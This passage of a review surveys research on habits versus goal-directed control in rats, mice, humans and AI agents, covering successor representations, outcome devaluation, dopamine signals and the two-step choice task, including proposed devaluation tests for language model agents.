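Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward, and rated which opening image led to the larger one. They then saw the sequences starting from the second image, much as the rat starts in the corridors. In some games the two rewards had switched places, and in others each second image led to the other's ending. Participants then rated the opening images again, without having seen them since the change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning.

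Participants changed their preferences more after the rewards moved than after the links moved (p < 0.01). A model-based learner would change equally in both conditions, and a model-free learner would change in neither. But participants also changed their preferences more after the links moved than in control games where nothing moved, which a learner using only a successor representation would not do. They answered most slowly after the links moved, as if some were working out the new route.

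People may learn about rewards faster than about links, and a model-based learner with this weakness would produce the same difference. The second experiment addressed this objection with 88 people who made choices to move through the rooms of a castle. It added a new condition. The equivalent for the rat would be a second door in corridor 2, leading to a room C worth only 1, which the rat would learn to ignore. Later, starting from corridor 2, the rat would discover that room C now held 20. Back at the junction, a planner would turn right, but a successor learner would still go left because its entry for turning right predicts room B.

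In this condition, people had to learn only about a reward, yet they switched less often than when the rewards at the ends had changed places, and about as often as when the links had changed. Slower learning about links cannot easily explain this result. Momennejad and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of model-based evaluation and the successor representation fitted the results best. They describe the mixture as a rough approximation of the brain's actual process. For instance, a person might mentally replay remembered steps during a rest and so update the successor representation, without planning at the moment of choice.

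*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* examines the objection further. It tests 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task, and its simulated learners include a model-based one with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

### Whether habits store values

The model-free learner and the value-free habit both go left after each change to the maze, so neither change can show whether a habit stores values. Habits are usually equated with model-free learning, but Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's proposal would separate the two. If a habit were a cached value, new experience of the outcome's worth should be enough to change it, whereas if it were a product of repetition, the person would have to stop repeating the action or practise another.

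In most experiments, people choose the better option more often, so reward and repetition rise together. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied the two independently in one task and removed external rewards in another. Options that participants had chosen more often in training produced stronger habits at test. But these habits had little relation to standard measures such as continuing to respond for a worthless outcome, and none of the measures predicted how habitual people said they were in daily life. Repetition can therefore strengthen a choice, but researchers have yet to show that other tests of habit measure this effect.

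### Action prediction errors in mice

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for the repetition rule in the brain. Many cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal reward prediction errors, but others become active when an animal moves. The researchers asked whether this movement signal could be an action prediction error. They studied mice, recording from the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. To earn a reward, the mice had to listen to a burst of tones and go to a port on one side if most were low or on the other side if most were high.

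A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body from the recording, and hardly responded to reward. Several further findings fitted an action prediction error:

- The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. Changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for most of the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made after the same sound.
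- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which made the usual movement less predictable. White noise alone produced no significant response in mice exploring an open arena.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

In the ventral striatum, by contrast, dopamine followed the pattern of a reward prediction error. Its response to a sound grew as the mice learned what the sound was worth.

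These recordings show only correlations, so the team also intervened. Destroying the tail of the striatum before training made mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy. Removing only the dopamine cells that connect to the tail had the same effects. In a separate test, the team gave mice a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning. The drug impaired mice during training but did not affect trained mice, which suggests that learning occurs in the tail.

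The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as the mice chose. Over the session, the mice became more likely to repeat the choice they had made during stimulation. The light did not make them more likely to choose that side on the same trial, and it had no significant effect when it came with the outcome instead of the choice. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation. Dopamine in the tail therefore strengthened the link between the sound and the movement without acting as a reward.

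A simulated learner that had only this teaching signal never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and then repeated those choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered it, and one with both signals learned faster. In the combined learner, the reward-based part found the right responses and the repetition-based part gradually took over, without a separate process to allocate control. The mice showed a similar progression. Silencing either of two types of cell in the tail had no significant effect on choices early in training, but the effects began to grow consistently once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

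The study leaves some doubt about whether the tail is entirely free of value. The team excluded eight mice meant for tail recordings because their dopamine responded to reward, then confirmed by microscopy that the fibre lay outside the tail in six of them. This is a reasonable check on where the fibres were, but whether dopamine in the tail responds to reward was part of what the study was testing. Dopamine there also responds to threats such as puffs of air, and other laboratories have interpreted it as a threat prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice and suggest that different groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

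The results also do not establish two systems of the kind Dickinson's definitions describe. The reward-based part of the simulation learns from reward prediction errors and does not plan. Greenstreet and colleagues note that a repetition-based system would explain why habits persist after outcome devaluation, but this is a prediction of such models. In the mice, they found a teaching signal that could build a habit.

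### Working memory and repetition in people

Collins reached a similar conclusion about people by reanalysing seven datasets from 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. The participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, and saw after each press whether they had been right. Each block had between two and six pictures. People could rely mostly on working memory when there were two or three, but with six they also needed a slower process, which researchers had taken to be model-free learning.

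Collins tested this by looking at mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a cat, and someone has pressed key 1 twice but never key 3. A model-free learner lowers the value of key 1 after each error, so its next mistake should more often be key 3. People did avoid their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, people favoured their earlier mistakes late in learning in the larger blocks.

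No version of working memory plus model-free learning that Collins tried reproduced this pattern, even when the model-free part did not learn from errors. The best model combined working memory with the habit equation above, which strengthens a key after every press, right or wrong. This model also fit best in the one dataset where feedback was sometimes misleading, which gave people reason to average over many trials.

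The habit process in the winning model is still somewhat sensitive to outcomes, however. Correct answers and errors both strengthen the tendency to press the key, but the learning rate can be smaller after an error.

Neither process can learn well alone. In the maze, a learner with only the habit equation would turn left or right at random on its first trip, and whichever turn it made would become more likely, so half of these learners would come to favour room B. A learner with only working memory could use its latest trips to find the better room, but it would soon forget them, and it would fail once it had more junctions to learn than it could hold. When the two work together, memory makes the better turn somewhat more common, and repetition makes that turn a habit that remains after the memory has faded.

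Collins confirmed this with simulated choices between two options, one of which paid more often. The habit process alone performed at chance, however large the difference between the options. When a memory of each option's last result controlled half of the choice, the habit process came to prefer the better option much as a model-free learner would, so an experimenter who saw only those choices could easily confuse the two.

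A model with all three processes fitted the data less well but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so Collins does not rule out a role for model-free learning in other tasks. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect such a role. Researchers tested people without feedback long after training, when working memory could no longer help, and people's choices followed the values a model-free learner would have stored. The picture task has no sequence of states to plan through, so it cannot show whether people also use model-based evaluation or a successor representation.

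Other evidence also counts against the standard model-free rule as a full account of such tasks. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time. The best conventional model combined cached values with a tendency to repeat choices, and it predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. Replacing its equations with neural networks that could learn any update from the same information raised this only to 60.8%. When the networks could also keep a richer memory of past rewards and choices, the figure rose to 68.3%, matching a general-purpose network with few constraints. This model still processed rewards and past choices in separate modules, which supports the division between learning from reward and learning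 from repetition, but not the usual equation for learning from reward.

The equation for repetition may also need to change. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict choices. For people choosing among four options, the programs replaced the chosen option's value with its latest reward instead of adjusting it gradually. In two programs, the tendency to repeat an option could drop to zero after a single different choice, and the researchers then found this pattern in the data. A habit built up over twenty trips in the maze would not vanish after one right turn. But the best option in these tasks keeps changing, and Nebe and colleagues point out that this probably discourages habits from forming. The resets may therefore describe a short-lived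 tendency to repeat choices, with slower habits following a different rule.

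## Testing whether an action depends on the current worth of its outcome

Outcome devaluation is an experiment that makes the first change to the maze, where the food in room A became worthless, with real animals. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how Adams and Dickinson developed the test for rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter trains the action, makes the outcome worthless somewhere else, tests the action without feedback and checks that the outcome lost its worth.

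### The reason for each step

Training has to give the animal a chance to learn which action earns which outcome. A rat that never learned that the lever delivers pellets may keep pressing out of ignorance, even after it learns that the pellets are bad. Experimenters can ask human participants which outcome each response earned and exclude anyone who does not know.

The devaluation then takes place away from the lever. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more, or lets it eat some and then injects lithium chloride, which causes nausea. If the nausea followed lever presses, the cached value of pressing would also fall, and both a model-free learner and a planner would stop. When the devaluation is separate from pressing, only an animal that can combine "the lever delivers pellets" with "pellets are bad" has a reason to press less.

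The test is run in extinction, meaning that the lever returns but pressing it earns no pellets. If pressing did earn pellets, the rat would learn during the test what pressing now brings. An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* illustrates this. Rats learned to press one lever when one stimulus was present and another lever when a second stimulus was present. Some then received lithium chloride to give them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning, and they came to eat far fewer of them. Others received a harmless salt solution. In the test without pellets, both groups still pressed the correct lever, and about equally often. Once the pellets returned, the lithium group pressed less than the other. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that the pressing was goal-directed all along.

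Pressing also declines in extinction because no food arrives, and a full rat may do less of everything. The experimenter must therefore compare the rat's pressing for the devalued food with either the pressing of rats whose food was not devalued or the same rat's pressing for a second food that was not devalued. Only a difference between the two counts as sensitivity to devaluation.

The last step is to check that the animal no longer wants the food, because otherwise an action could be mistaken for a habit. The experimenter can offer the food and see whether the rat eats it. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes another check, in which rats could press for the food again for 15 minutes on the day after the extinction test. Rats that no longer want the food should soon work less for it. This check has to come after the main test because it provides the feedback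 that the main test withholds. Eder and Dignath (2019) point out in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that even with lithium chloride, a rat can start refusing the food before the aversion is complete.

### Weakening the link between action and outcome

The companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome's worth alone and weakens its link to the action.

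In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats learned to earn a reward with a sequence of five lever presses, then took a ten-trial test without rewards. Over the next three days, they could still earn rewards in ten trials per session, but they also received a free reward in each interval between trials, so about half their rewards were free. The experimenters then repeated the unrewarded test and compared each rat's pressing in the two tests.

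As with devaluation, a drop in pressing suggests goal-directed control. The drop is harder to interpret here, however, because the rat keeps pressing and collecting food for days while the link between the two changes. The rat may press less because it gradually relearns, or because it spends more time where the free food arrives, rather than because it knows that the lever matters less.

### Adams's rats

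The contrast between moderately and extensively trained rats goes back to Adams's *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Some rats made 100 rewarded lever presses for sucrose pellets and others made 500. Adams then used lithium chloride to give some of the rats an aversion to the pellets, and tested all of them in extinction. Rats with the aversion pressed less than rats without it after 100 rewarded presses, but the aversion made little difference after 500.

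Repetition does not always have this effect. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which rats learned two actions that earned two different foods. Even after extensive training, turning the rats against one food selectively reduced the action that earned it. De Wit and colleagues report that in other experiments, rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed however long the training lasted. Habits also form more readily when a reward becomes available only after a delay, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when every few presses earn a reward.

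The rats that had learned two actions often kept working a little for the food they now disliked, which some researchers took as a sign of a partial habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that a rat may instead press to find out whether the lever still delivers nothing, or because it still wants the food somewhat.

### Five failures to produce habits in people

If Adams's result held for people, longer practice should make them less sensitive to devaluation. When de Wit and colleagues published their experiments, only one study had shown this. In that study, published in 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. In the extinction test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

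De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016. The last two attempts repeated Tricomi's procedure closely.

| What people worked for | Participants | Training | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks to the wrists | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one shock device |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
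| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses on average | Eating one snack until full |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses on average | Eating one snack until full |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the one that was still valued, and longer training did not reliably reduce the difference. In the first experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected shock by 74% and to the other signal by only 2%. In the Amsterdam experiment, the difference between the two snacks after devaluation was 1.41 presses per second with one day of training and 1.39 with three.

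The noise experiment came closest to the expected effect. People with 48 trials per signal were less sensitive to the outcome's current worth than people with 4, but those with 96 trials were not, which is hard to explain if repetition was building a habit. For three of the other experiments, a statistical comparison favored no training effect by a factor of about four, which is moderate evidence.

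In Amsterdam, people with more training were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Their actions felt more automatic in that respect but remained as sensitive to the outcome as before.

These failures do not show that people cannot form habits. Participants in both snack experiments still pressed quite often for the food they had just eaten, which is consistent with habit, although the amount of training did not change how often they did so. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days, with an average of 66. Some experiments have since found an effect of practice by forcing people to respond very quickly.

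### When the outcome has not lost its worth

Tricomi's participants had worked inside a noisy brain scanner, and de Wit and colleagues wondered whether the stress had encouraged habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) review two later replications in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Pool and colleagues ran the procedure at several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner, as Tricomi had. Neither study found that three days of training made people less sensitive to the outcome's current worth than one day did.

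Both teams then looked at individuals and found that most people in both groups had hardly changed their pressing after eating the snack. They concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to produce habits, so more training could not add anything.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test. They could have pressed because they wanted a snack for later, thought the aim was a high score, or were bored. In each case, the action would be goal-directed, but toward a goal the experimenter had failed to remove.

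To test this, the team replaced snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount of money. After training, the team told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. They analyzed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. They excluded another 16 who had failed a test of which picture went with which reward.

The researchers measured each person's adjustment as follows:

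adjustment = (V₂ − V₁) − (D₂ − D₁)

V₁ and V₂ are the rates of pressing for the outcome that kept its worth, before and after the devaluation. D₁ and D₂ are the corresponding rates for the devalued outcome. Suppose someone presses three times a second for each outcome, then stops pressing for gold, the devalued one, and keeps pressing for the other at the same rate. Their adjustment is 0 − (−3) = 3. Someone who ignores the announcement has an adjustment of 0.

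More training again did not reduce sensitivity. A statistical procedure placed 71 of the 107 participants in the more sensitive of two groups. This group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training (77%) but only 31 of the 55 with one day (56%). If the task had produced strong habits within a day, most people should have been insensitive, and extra training should not have made them more flexible. Most people in the less sensitive group also adjusted to some extent.

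Before the test, participants rated how pleasant they found each outcome. The less sensitive group rated the devalued outcome higher than the others did, which may explain why they adjusted less. Across all participants, the difference between their ratings of the two outcomes correlated with the adjustment (ρ = 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The team also reanalysed the snack data and found similar but weaker correlations between the change in pleasantness and the change in pressing, 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Changes in hunger did not predict the change in pressing in either dataset.

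Some people also counted as insensitive because their low initial press rate limited how large their adjustment could be. If someone initially pressed 0.2 times a second and stopped completely for gold, the adjustment would be only 0.2, close to that of someone who had ignored the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that some participants in their less sensitive group had never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test.

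This is good evidence that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look habitual, but it does not explain every case of insensitivity. The correlations are modest, and the researchers had not planned the reanalyses. The experiment also changed the reward and the method of devaluation at the same time, and it had no comparison group that ate snacks. An explicit announcement might encourage people to think about consequences, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that tasks that do detect habits also use instructions.

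Research on cues supports the same explanation. A picture that people associate with a particular reward usually makes them work harder for it, sometimes even after the reward has been devalued. Eder and Dignath used lemonade as the reward and spoiled it with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink what they earned after each block of the test, the picture no longer made them work harder for the spoiled lemonade. When they could take it away in bottles, the picture had no effect in the first block but did in the second. Smokers who had just had a cigarette also kept working for more, which makes sense if they expected to want one later.

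An experimenter has to check that the outcome has lost its worth for each participant, because the group's average rating can fall even if some participants still want the outcome. These participants are the most likely to look habitual.

### A proposed devaluation test for machines

Even when devaluation works, a person who keeps responding may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, because the test measures only the balance between them. The distinction matters in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people repeat actions despite unwanted consequences. Gillan and colleagues found that patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned and more often kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. De Wit and colleagues take their own failures to produce this insensitivity through repetition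 as further support for weak goal-directed control.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an experiment on an AI agent that could separate the two explanations, but they have not run it. Two identical copies of the agent would learn from rewards which response to give to each cue, one training briefly and the other at length. This comparison is cleaner than the one Adams could make with rats, which differ in more than their training.

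The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or openly, by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. As with rats, the agent would get no feedback during the test. For a language model, feedback must be kept out of the text it reads as well as its weight updates, because recent results in its input can change what it does next without further training.

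A copy that keeps responding for the worthless outcome would then undergo two more tests. One asks which outcome each response earns. The other silences the pathway that leads directly from the cue to the response, by disabling the parts of the network that carry it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Brief and extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
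|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after both | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |
| Excess habit | Insensitivity only after extended training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |

If a strong habit overrides an intact goal-directed process, removing the habit should let that process control the response. But if the agent never properly learned what each response earns, it cannot take the devaluation into account even after the habit is removed.

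The silencing test is the most informative of the three but also the hardest to carry out. Researchers must already be able to tell the network's habitual and goal-directed components apart, but a test for two controllers is meant to find out whether such components exist. Schulz and Scheuber accept this limit. Researchers who cannot separate the components would have to rely on the behavioral tests.

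Long training may also damage a network in general or make it slower to learn anything new. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend checking that unrelated abilities are intact and training another copy for the same number of steps on neutral material. The human experiments suggest also giving the agent a direct choice between the two outcomes after devaluation. Without this check, an agent that never registered a silent change in value could be mistaken for a habitual one.

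A clear result would show that one of the explanations is enough to produce the behavior in that agent. It would not show that the same thing happens in patients, but researchers could use it to decide which explanation to test first and what to measure.

### How text about habits could fake the result

Unlike a rat, a language model has learned from text about outcome devaluation and habit, including textbooks, research papers and stories that describe actions persisting after long repetition. A model that reads that it has pressed a button thousands of times might press again because such stories usually continue that way. The same knowledge could also lead it to imitate goal-directed control, since a sensible character stops working for a prize after hearing that it is worthless.

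When an experimenter produces a behavior through text that the agent reads, the behavior may be a continuation of that text rather than a habit. One of the two checks Schulz and Scheuber suggest is to have language models from other developers read the same text and predict the result. If they predict it correctly, the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The agent may still have a habit, because an agent with one would give the same answers.

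Schulz and Scheuber tried this method on a study that had reported anxiety in GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The model's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted that a human reader's scores would change in the same directions and by similar amounts, so GPT-4's scores alone were not evidence of an anxious state.

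When training has changed the agent's weights, there may be no such text for another model to read. Researchers can instead test a "told copy", which is the agent as it was before training, with a description of the training history in its input. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, a description is enough to produce the behavior. If it does not, but can use such descriptions in other tasks, the training did something the description could not.

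Even then, rewards could have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as someone who acts compulsively. To test for this, the experimenter can tell a copy that was not trained with rewards to play that character and see whether it behaves the same way. Silencing the pathway avoids part of the problem, because the agent reads the same input before and after, so the input cannot explain a change in its response.

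Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in one. None of the studies that used a machine trained on text had tested predictions from other models or a told copy. One of the 43 was their own study of 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in each pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. The link between action and reward therefore affected later learning, but they did not test whether the model would stop an established action once that link was gone.

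### A simulated agent and a useless key

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated devaluation in a robot that had never learned from text. The robot saw a T-shaped maze through a camera and learned from rewards to leave by the left exit. Its network combined two proposals for each movement. The habitual proposal depended only on what the robot had seen. The goal-directed proposal came from a search for movements that would lead to a goal shown to it as an image.

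The researchers trained agents for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, with 50 simulations for each length. To devalue the left exit, they replaced the goal image with one of the right exit and watched the next two trips. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps clearly shifted to the right exit. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the shift was weaker and the habitual proposal carried more weight. Some agents headed left before turning back.

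This result resembles Adams's, but Han and colleagues built the two proposals into the network, so the simulation shows how two such processes could produce the effect of overtraining, not that training creates them. The tests also differed. The new goal image showed the agent where to go, whereas Adams's rats had to work out what the food's loss of worth meant for the lever. The agent also kept learning during the test, although two trips gave it little time to do so.

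In a related simulation, the researchers followed the agents for longer after the left exit stopped giving a reward. Agents with more training took longer to change their behavior, but only partly because of habit. Their habitual proposals became less certain after the change, so the agents relied more on the goal-directed process, which also needed time to adapt. Measuring how slowly agents relearn is therefore a poor substitute for testing them immediately after the change.

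Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in a grid described in text. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it.

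Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the key worked somewhat like a cue that triggers a habit. But this was not a devaluation test, because the researchers had not trained the model to collect keys in the grid and then made the keys useless, so they had no earlier behavior to compare. The model may also have wrongly believed that it needed the key, in which case fetching it was goal-directed.

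A devaluation test could start by rewarding a model for fetching keys that open doors, with some copies trained for much longer than others. The experimenter would then tell each copy that no doors remained, ask it what the key was for, and let it move without feedback. If a copy identified the key as useless but went to it anyway, that would be evidence of a habit. The evidence would be stronger if only the copies with long training did this, while those with less training went straight to the goal.

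## Testing for planning with a two-step choice task

In a devaluation experiment, researchers change an outcome's worth once and identify a habit when behavior doesn't change in response. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which the outcomes' worth keeps changing. After certain trials, a planner and a model-free learner should change their next choice in opposite directions, so researchers can identify either controller by a change in behavior. Each person makes about 200 such choices. The task became a very common way to measure planning in people, and researchers have given versions of it to monkeys and language models.

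### Spaceships and planets

Many later versions use a story about space travel, which is easier to follow than the original. The player first chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet on 70% of trips and to the purple planet on the other 30%, and ship B does the opposite. These probabilities never change. On either planet, the player then chooses between two aliens, and the chosen alien gives either a piece of treasure or nothing. Each of the four aliens has its own chance of giving treasure, which drifts a little from trial to trial but stays between 25% and 75%.

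The original task used Tibetan characters instead of ships and aliens, and paid money as the reward. Participants knew that each first choice led mainly to one of the two second stages, but they had to discover which. They practised for 50 trials before the experiment.

The rare trips distinguish a model-free learner from a planner. Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on the purple planet and gets treasure. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take ship A again, because taking it ended in a reward. A planner learns that the purple planet is better than it seemed and becomes less likely to take ship A, because ship B usually flies there.

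| Last trip and result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | More likely to repeat the ship | More likely to repeat the ship |
| Usual planet, nothing | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unusual planet, treasure | More likely | Less likely |
| Unusual planet, nothing | Less likely | More likely |

In a statistical analysis, model-free learning appears as an overall effect of reward on repeating the first choice. Planning appears as an interaction, in which the effect of reward depends on whether the trip that led to it was common or rare. Someone who uses both methods should show both effects.

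### Mixing two kinds of value

The analysis of repeated choices looks back only one trial. To use the whole sequence, researchers fit an equation to each person's choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, set out the standard version, which gives each ship a weighted average of two values:

Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

Q_MB(a) is the planner's value for ship a, and Q_MF(a) is the model-free learner's value for it. The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. The softmax rule then turns the combined values into probabilities of choosing each ship.

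Suppose the player thinks the better alien on the red planet pays 80% of the time and the better alien on the purple planet pays 30% of the time. The planner multiplies each of these values by the chance of reaching that planet:

- Ship A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65
- Ship B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

Suppose also that several recent trips in ship B happened to end in treasure, so the model-free values are 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. The planner prefers A by 0.20, and the model-free learner prefers B by the same amount. At w = 0.5, the two preferences cancel, so both ships have a combined value of 0.525 and the player chooses at random. At w = 0.8, ship A has the higher combined value, 0.60 compared with 0.48 for ship B.

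Now the player takes ship A, lands on the purple planet and gets treasure from the better alien. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of that alien rises from 0.30 to 0.65. The planner's values become 0.755 for A and 0.695 for B, so its preference for A shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06. The model-free method instead becomes more favourable to A, whose value rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and overtakes B's.

This model-free update credits the ship directly with the treasure. The model-free learner in the maze passed values back one step at a time, so here it would first credit the ship with the stored value of the alien it led to. The full model can blend the two, using a parameter λ that is 1 when only the final reward counts and 0 when only the stored value counts.

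### A mixture in choices and in the striatum

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, who each made 201 pairs of choices in a brain scanner. The model-free and model-based signs were both highly significant in the group. The model-free sign was clear in 14 people, the model-based sign in 10, and both in 7. The fitted weights had a median of 0.39, and the middle half lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The median λ was 0.57. A model with both kinds of value fitted the group's choices better than a model with either kind alone.

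In the worked example, a weight of 0.39 would give ship B a lead of only 0.044. With this experiment's typical β of 5.19, the player would choose B 56% of the time. A single choice is therefore very weak evidence about w, and researchers need a long series of choices to estimate it.

Daw and colleagues used the scans to examine whether the model-free values came from a separate learner. Activity in the ventral striatum follows reward prediction errors, and researchers had usually attributed this signal to model-free learning. If that were correct, the signal should not have reflected the links between first choices and second stages, even in people whose choices did. Instead, the activity fitted prediction errors based on a mixture of model-free and model-based values. People whose choices were more model-based also had a more model-based signal.

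Activity at the start of the next trial gave weaker support. It depended on the previous reward, as model-free learning predicts. On average, the kind of trip did not significantly change this effect, though it made a larger difference in people with a higher w.

The two-step experiment gave psychologists their standard measure of two controllers, and it also led Daw and colleagues to question whether the brain has a separate model-free learner at all. They suggested that model-free and model-based values might mix early, with planning helping to train the model-free system. But scanners measure blood oxygen, which reflects other activity besides dopamine, so the two kinds of value could have come from different sources in the same region. Later researchers argued that flaws in this sort of analysis probably created the apparent mixture. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they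 found no model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum. Neither side's result supports a purely model-free signal in that region.

Single-cell recordings avoid some of the limits of scanning. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* covers four brain regions in macaques performing a two-step task. According to a reviewer's summary of the paper, all four regions appeared to carry some of the relevant information. Model-based information was stronger in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate, which is part of the striatum, but this is only a difference of degree.

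### Simple rules that look like planning

A player can produce the planner's pattern without planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a learner that treats the result of the last trial as a cue for the next choice. In the space version, it would come to follow four fixed rules:

- after treasure on the red planet, take ship A;
- after treasure on the purple planet, take ship B;
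- after nothing on the red planet, take ship B;
- after nothing on the purple planet, take ship A.

A player who follows these rules, takes ship A, lands on the purple planet and finds treasure will switch to ship B, as a planner tends to. The rules also match a planner's behavior in the other three kinds of trial. But the player never considers where a ship goes. Each rule links a situation to a response, and the player can acquire all four by model-free learning.

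The rules imitate planning imperfectly because they use only the last trial, while a planner's choice depends on many earlier trials, especially recent ones. An analysis that includes earlier trials can distinguish the rules from planning. On the original task, the rules also produced only a weak version of the planner's pattern, because a single payment there is poor evidence that a planet is currently the better one.

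Akam and colleagues also simulated a more sophisticated learner, which keeps a running estimate of which planet gives more reward and always takes the ship associated with it. Its choices closely resembled a planner's even when the analysis included earlier trials. In simulations, the researchers could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but this works only if researchers include the right alternative model.

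Practice gives players time to learn such shortcuts. Economides and colleagues used this task and found that trained players kept choosing in a model-based way while remembering numbers. Akam and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts may contribute to planning that seems to become automatic.

Changing the task can also make a model-free learner look like a planner. Animals may not put effort into a task in which good choices earn little more reward than bad ones, so Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler version with larger differences in reward. Each first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time. Each second stage had only one option, rewarded 80% of the time in one stage and 20% in the other, and these probabilities swapped at intervals. In this version, a purely model-free learner showed the interaction between reward and transition type expected of a planner.

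This happened because a model-free learner tends to prefer a ship most strongly when that ship is the better one. The better ship also produces more usual trips that end in treasure and more unusual trips that end in nothing. A planner repeats its choice after both kinds of trip. The model-free learner does too, but only because it already preferred that ship. When the analysis also accounted for whether each choice had been the better one, the false sign of planning disappeared. This problem is very small in the original task.

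Experimenters can also design the task so that fixed rules fail. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare links sometimes swap. In the space version, ship A would start flying mainly to the purple planet after a swap. A player who still took ship A after finding treasure on the red planet would usually end up on the wrong planet, while a planner could learn the new link and choose correctly.

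### Planning that barely raises earnings

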